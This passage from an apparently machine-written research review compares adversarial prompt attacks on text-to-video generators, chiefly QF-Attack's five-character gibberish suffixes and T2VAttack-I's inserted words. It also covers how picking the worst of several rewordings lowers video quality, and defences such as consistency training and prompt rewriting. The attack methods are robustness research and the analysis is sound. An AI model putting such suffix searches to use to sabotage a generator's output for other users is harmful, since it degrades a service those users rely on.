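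A fairer comparison would give QF-Attack 64 queries as well. The genetic algorithm scores about 1,000 strings with the encoder, so the attacker could make videos from the 64 that move the vector furthest and keep the one that gives the worst video. The comparison should also test 64 random five-character suffixes and retest every winning prompt with new seeds. If the encoder's choices did no more damage than random suffixes, the distance a string moves the vector would be useless even for narrowing down the candidates.

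The position of the added text explains less of the gap. QF-Attack adds its characters at the end of the prompt, and T2VAttack-I's word still lowered ModelScope's score by 20.0 points when Li and colleagues put it there.

The kind of text probably matters more. A stray noun gives the generator something new to draw, which five characters of gibberish usually don't. Li and colleagues' semantic tests reflect this difference, with QF-Attack's prompts keeping a similarity in meaning of 0.92 to 0.93, compared with 0.89 to 0.90 for T2VAttack-I.

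QF-Attack scores worse on their measure of similarity in form, at 0.81 to 0.84 against 0.91. Li and colleagues explain that the tokeniser lowers the score by breaking gibberish into several pieces. The difference nearly disappears when similarity is measured in characters. For "a panda cooking in the kitchen", adding a space and five characters gives a similarity of 0.83, while adding "marmot" and a space gives 0.81.

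### How much choosing the worst wording matters

No 2026 study seems to repeat or dispute this comparison, or to test another prompt attack on video generators that isn't mainly about safety filters. The closest, *VARI* (Zhu, Chan and colleagues, 2026), tests ordinary rewording. It gave HunyuanVideo-1.5, a successor to the model that Li and colleagues attacked, five versions of each prompt with the same meaning. For example, "A boy reading in front of a bench" could become "A bench is positioned behind a boy who is reading". Human reviewers checked 100 of these sets of prompts and found that every version kept the original meaning in 97 of them.

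On the semantic tests in the VBench benchmark, the score averaged 68.3 across all wordings and 61.3 for the worst wording in each group. Picking the worst of five sensible prompts therefore lowered the average by 7 points, without gibberish, stray nouns or a search of the encoder. These points aren't on the same scale as T2VAttack's, and random variation in the videos or their scores probably contributes to the gap. Even so, the result shows how much an attacker can gain by comparing several outputs and keeping the worst.

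Zhu and colleagues then trained the generator to respond more consistently to different wordings, changing only the video transformer and not the text encoders. The score for the worst wording rose to 68.7, and the average gap between the best and worst wordings fell from 11.7 to 5.8 points. They scored the videos with the official benchmark tools instead of reusing the scores that guided training. The result shows that a generator can become less sensitive to wording without any change to its text vectors, which supports Li and colleagues' broader point that the encoder alone doesn't determine the outcome. Zhu and colleagues didn't test whether the training also protects against gibberish or stray words.

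### Less is known about the other three generators

The displacement analysis covers only ModelScope. On the other three generators, the attack may have failed earlier, by not moving the text vectors much. T5 and Llama, unlike CLIP, have no summary vector trained to match images, and Li and colleagues don't specify how they reduced each encoder's output to a single cosine similarity. Displacements for all four generators would show whether a failed edit left the encoder's output nearly unchanged or changed it with little effect on the video.

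Llama isn't HunyuanVideo's only text encoder. According to *HunyuanVideo* (2024), the generator's technical report, a single vector from a CLIP model also guides the whole video as a summary of the prompt. A suffix chosen to disrupt Llama reaches CLIP too, but it acts on CLIP much like a random string, which usually does little harm. An attack on both encoders at once would be a fairer test. On SDXL, such an attack worked nearly as well as a single-encoder attack did on Stable Diffusion v1.5.

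HunyuanVideo rewrites each prompt to resemble the captions used in training, which might also remove the suffix before either encoder receives it. Li and colleagues attribute T2VAttack-I's weaker effect on HunyuanVideo to this rewriting, which could also explain why QF-Attack lowered the semantic score least there.

Rewriting prompts doesn't make a generator insensitive to wording, however. Zhu and colleagues tested HunyuanVideo-1.5's official rewriting on T2V-CompBench, a benchmark for scenes that combine several objects, attributes and actions. Rewriting raised the score for the worst wording from 44.5 to 53.1, but the gap between the best and worst wordings grew from 4.9 to 6.9 points.
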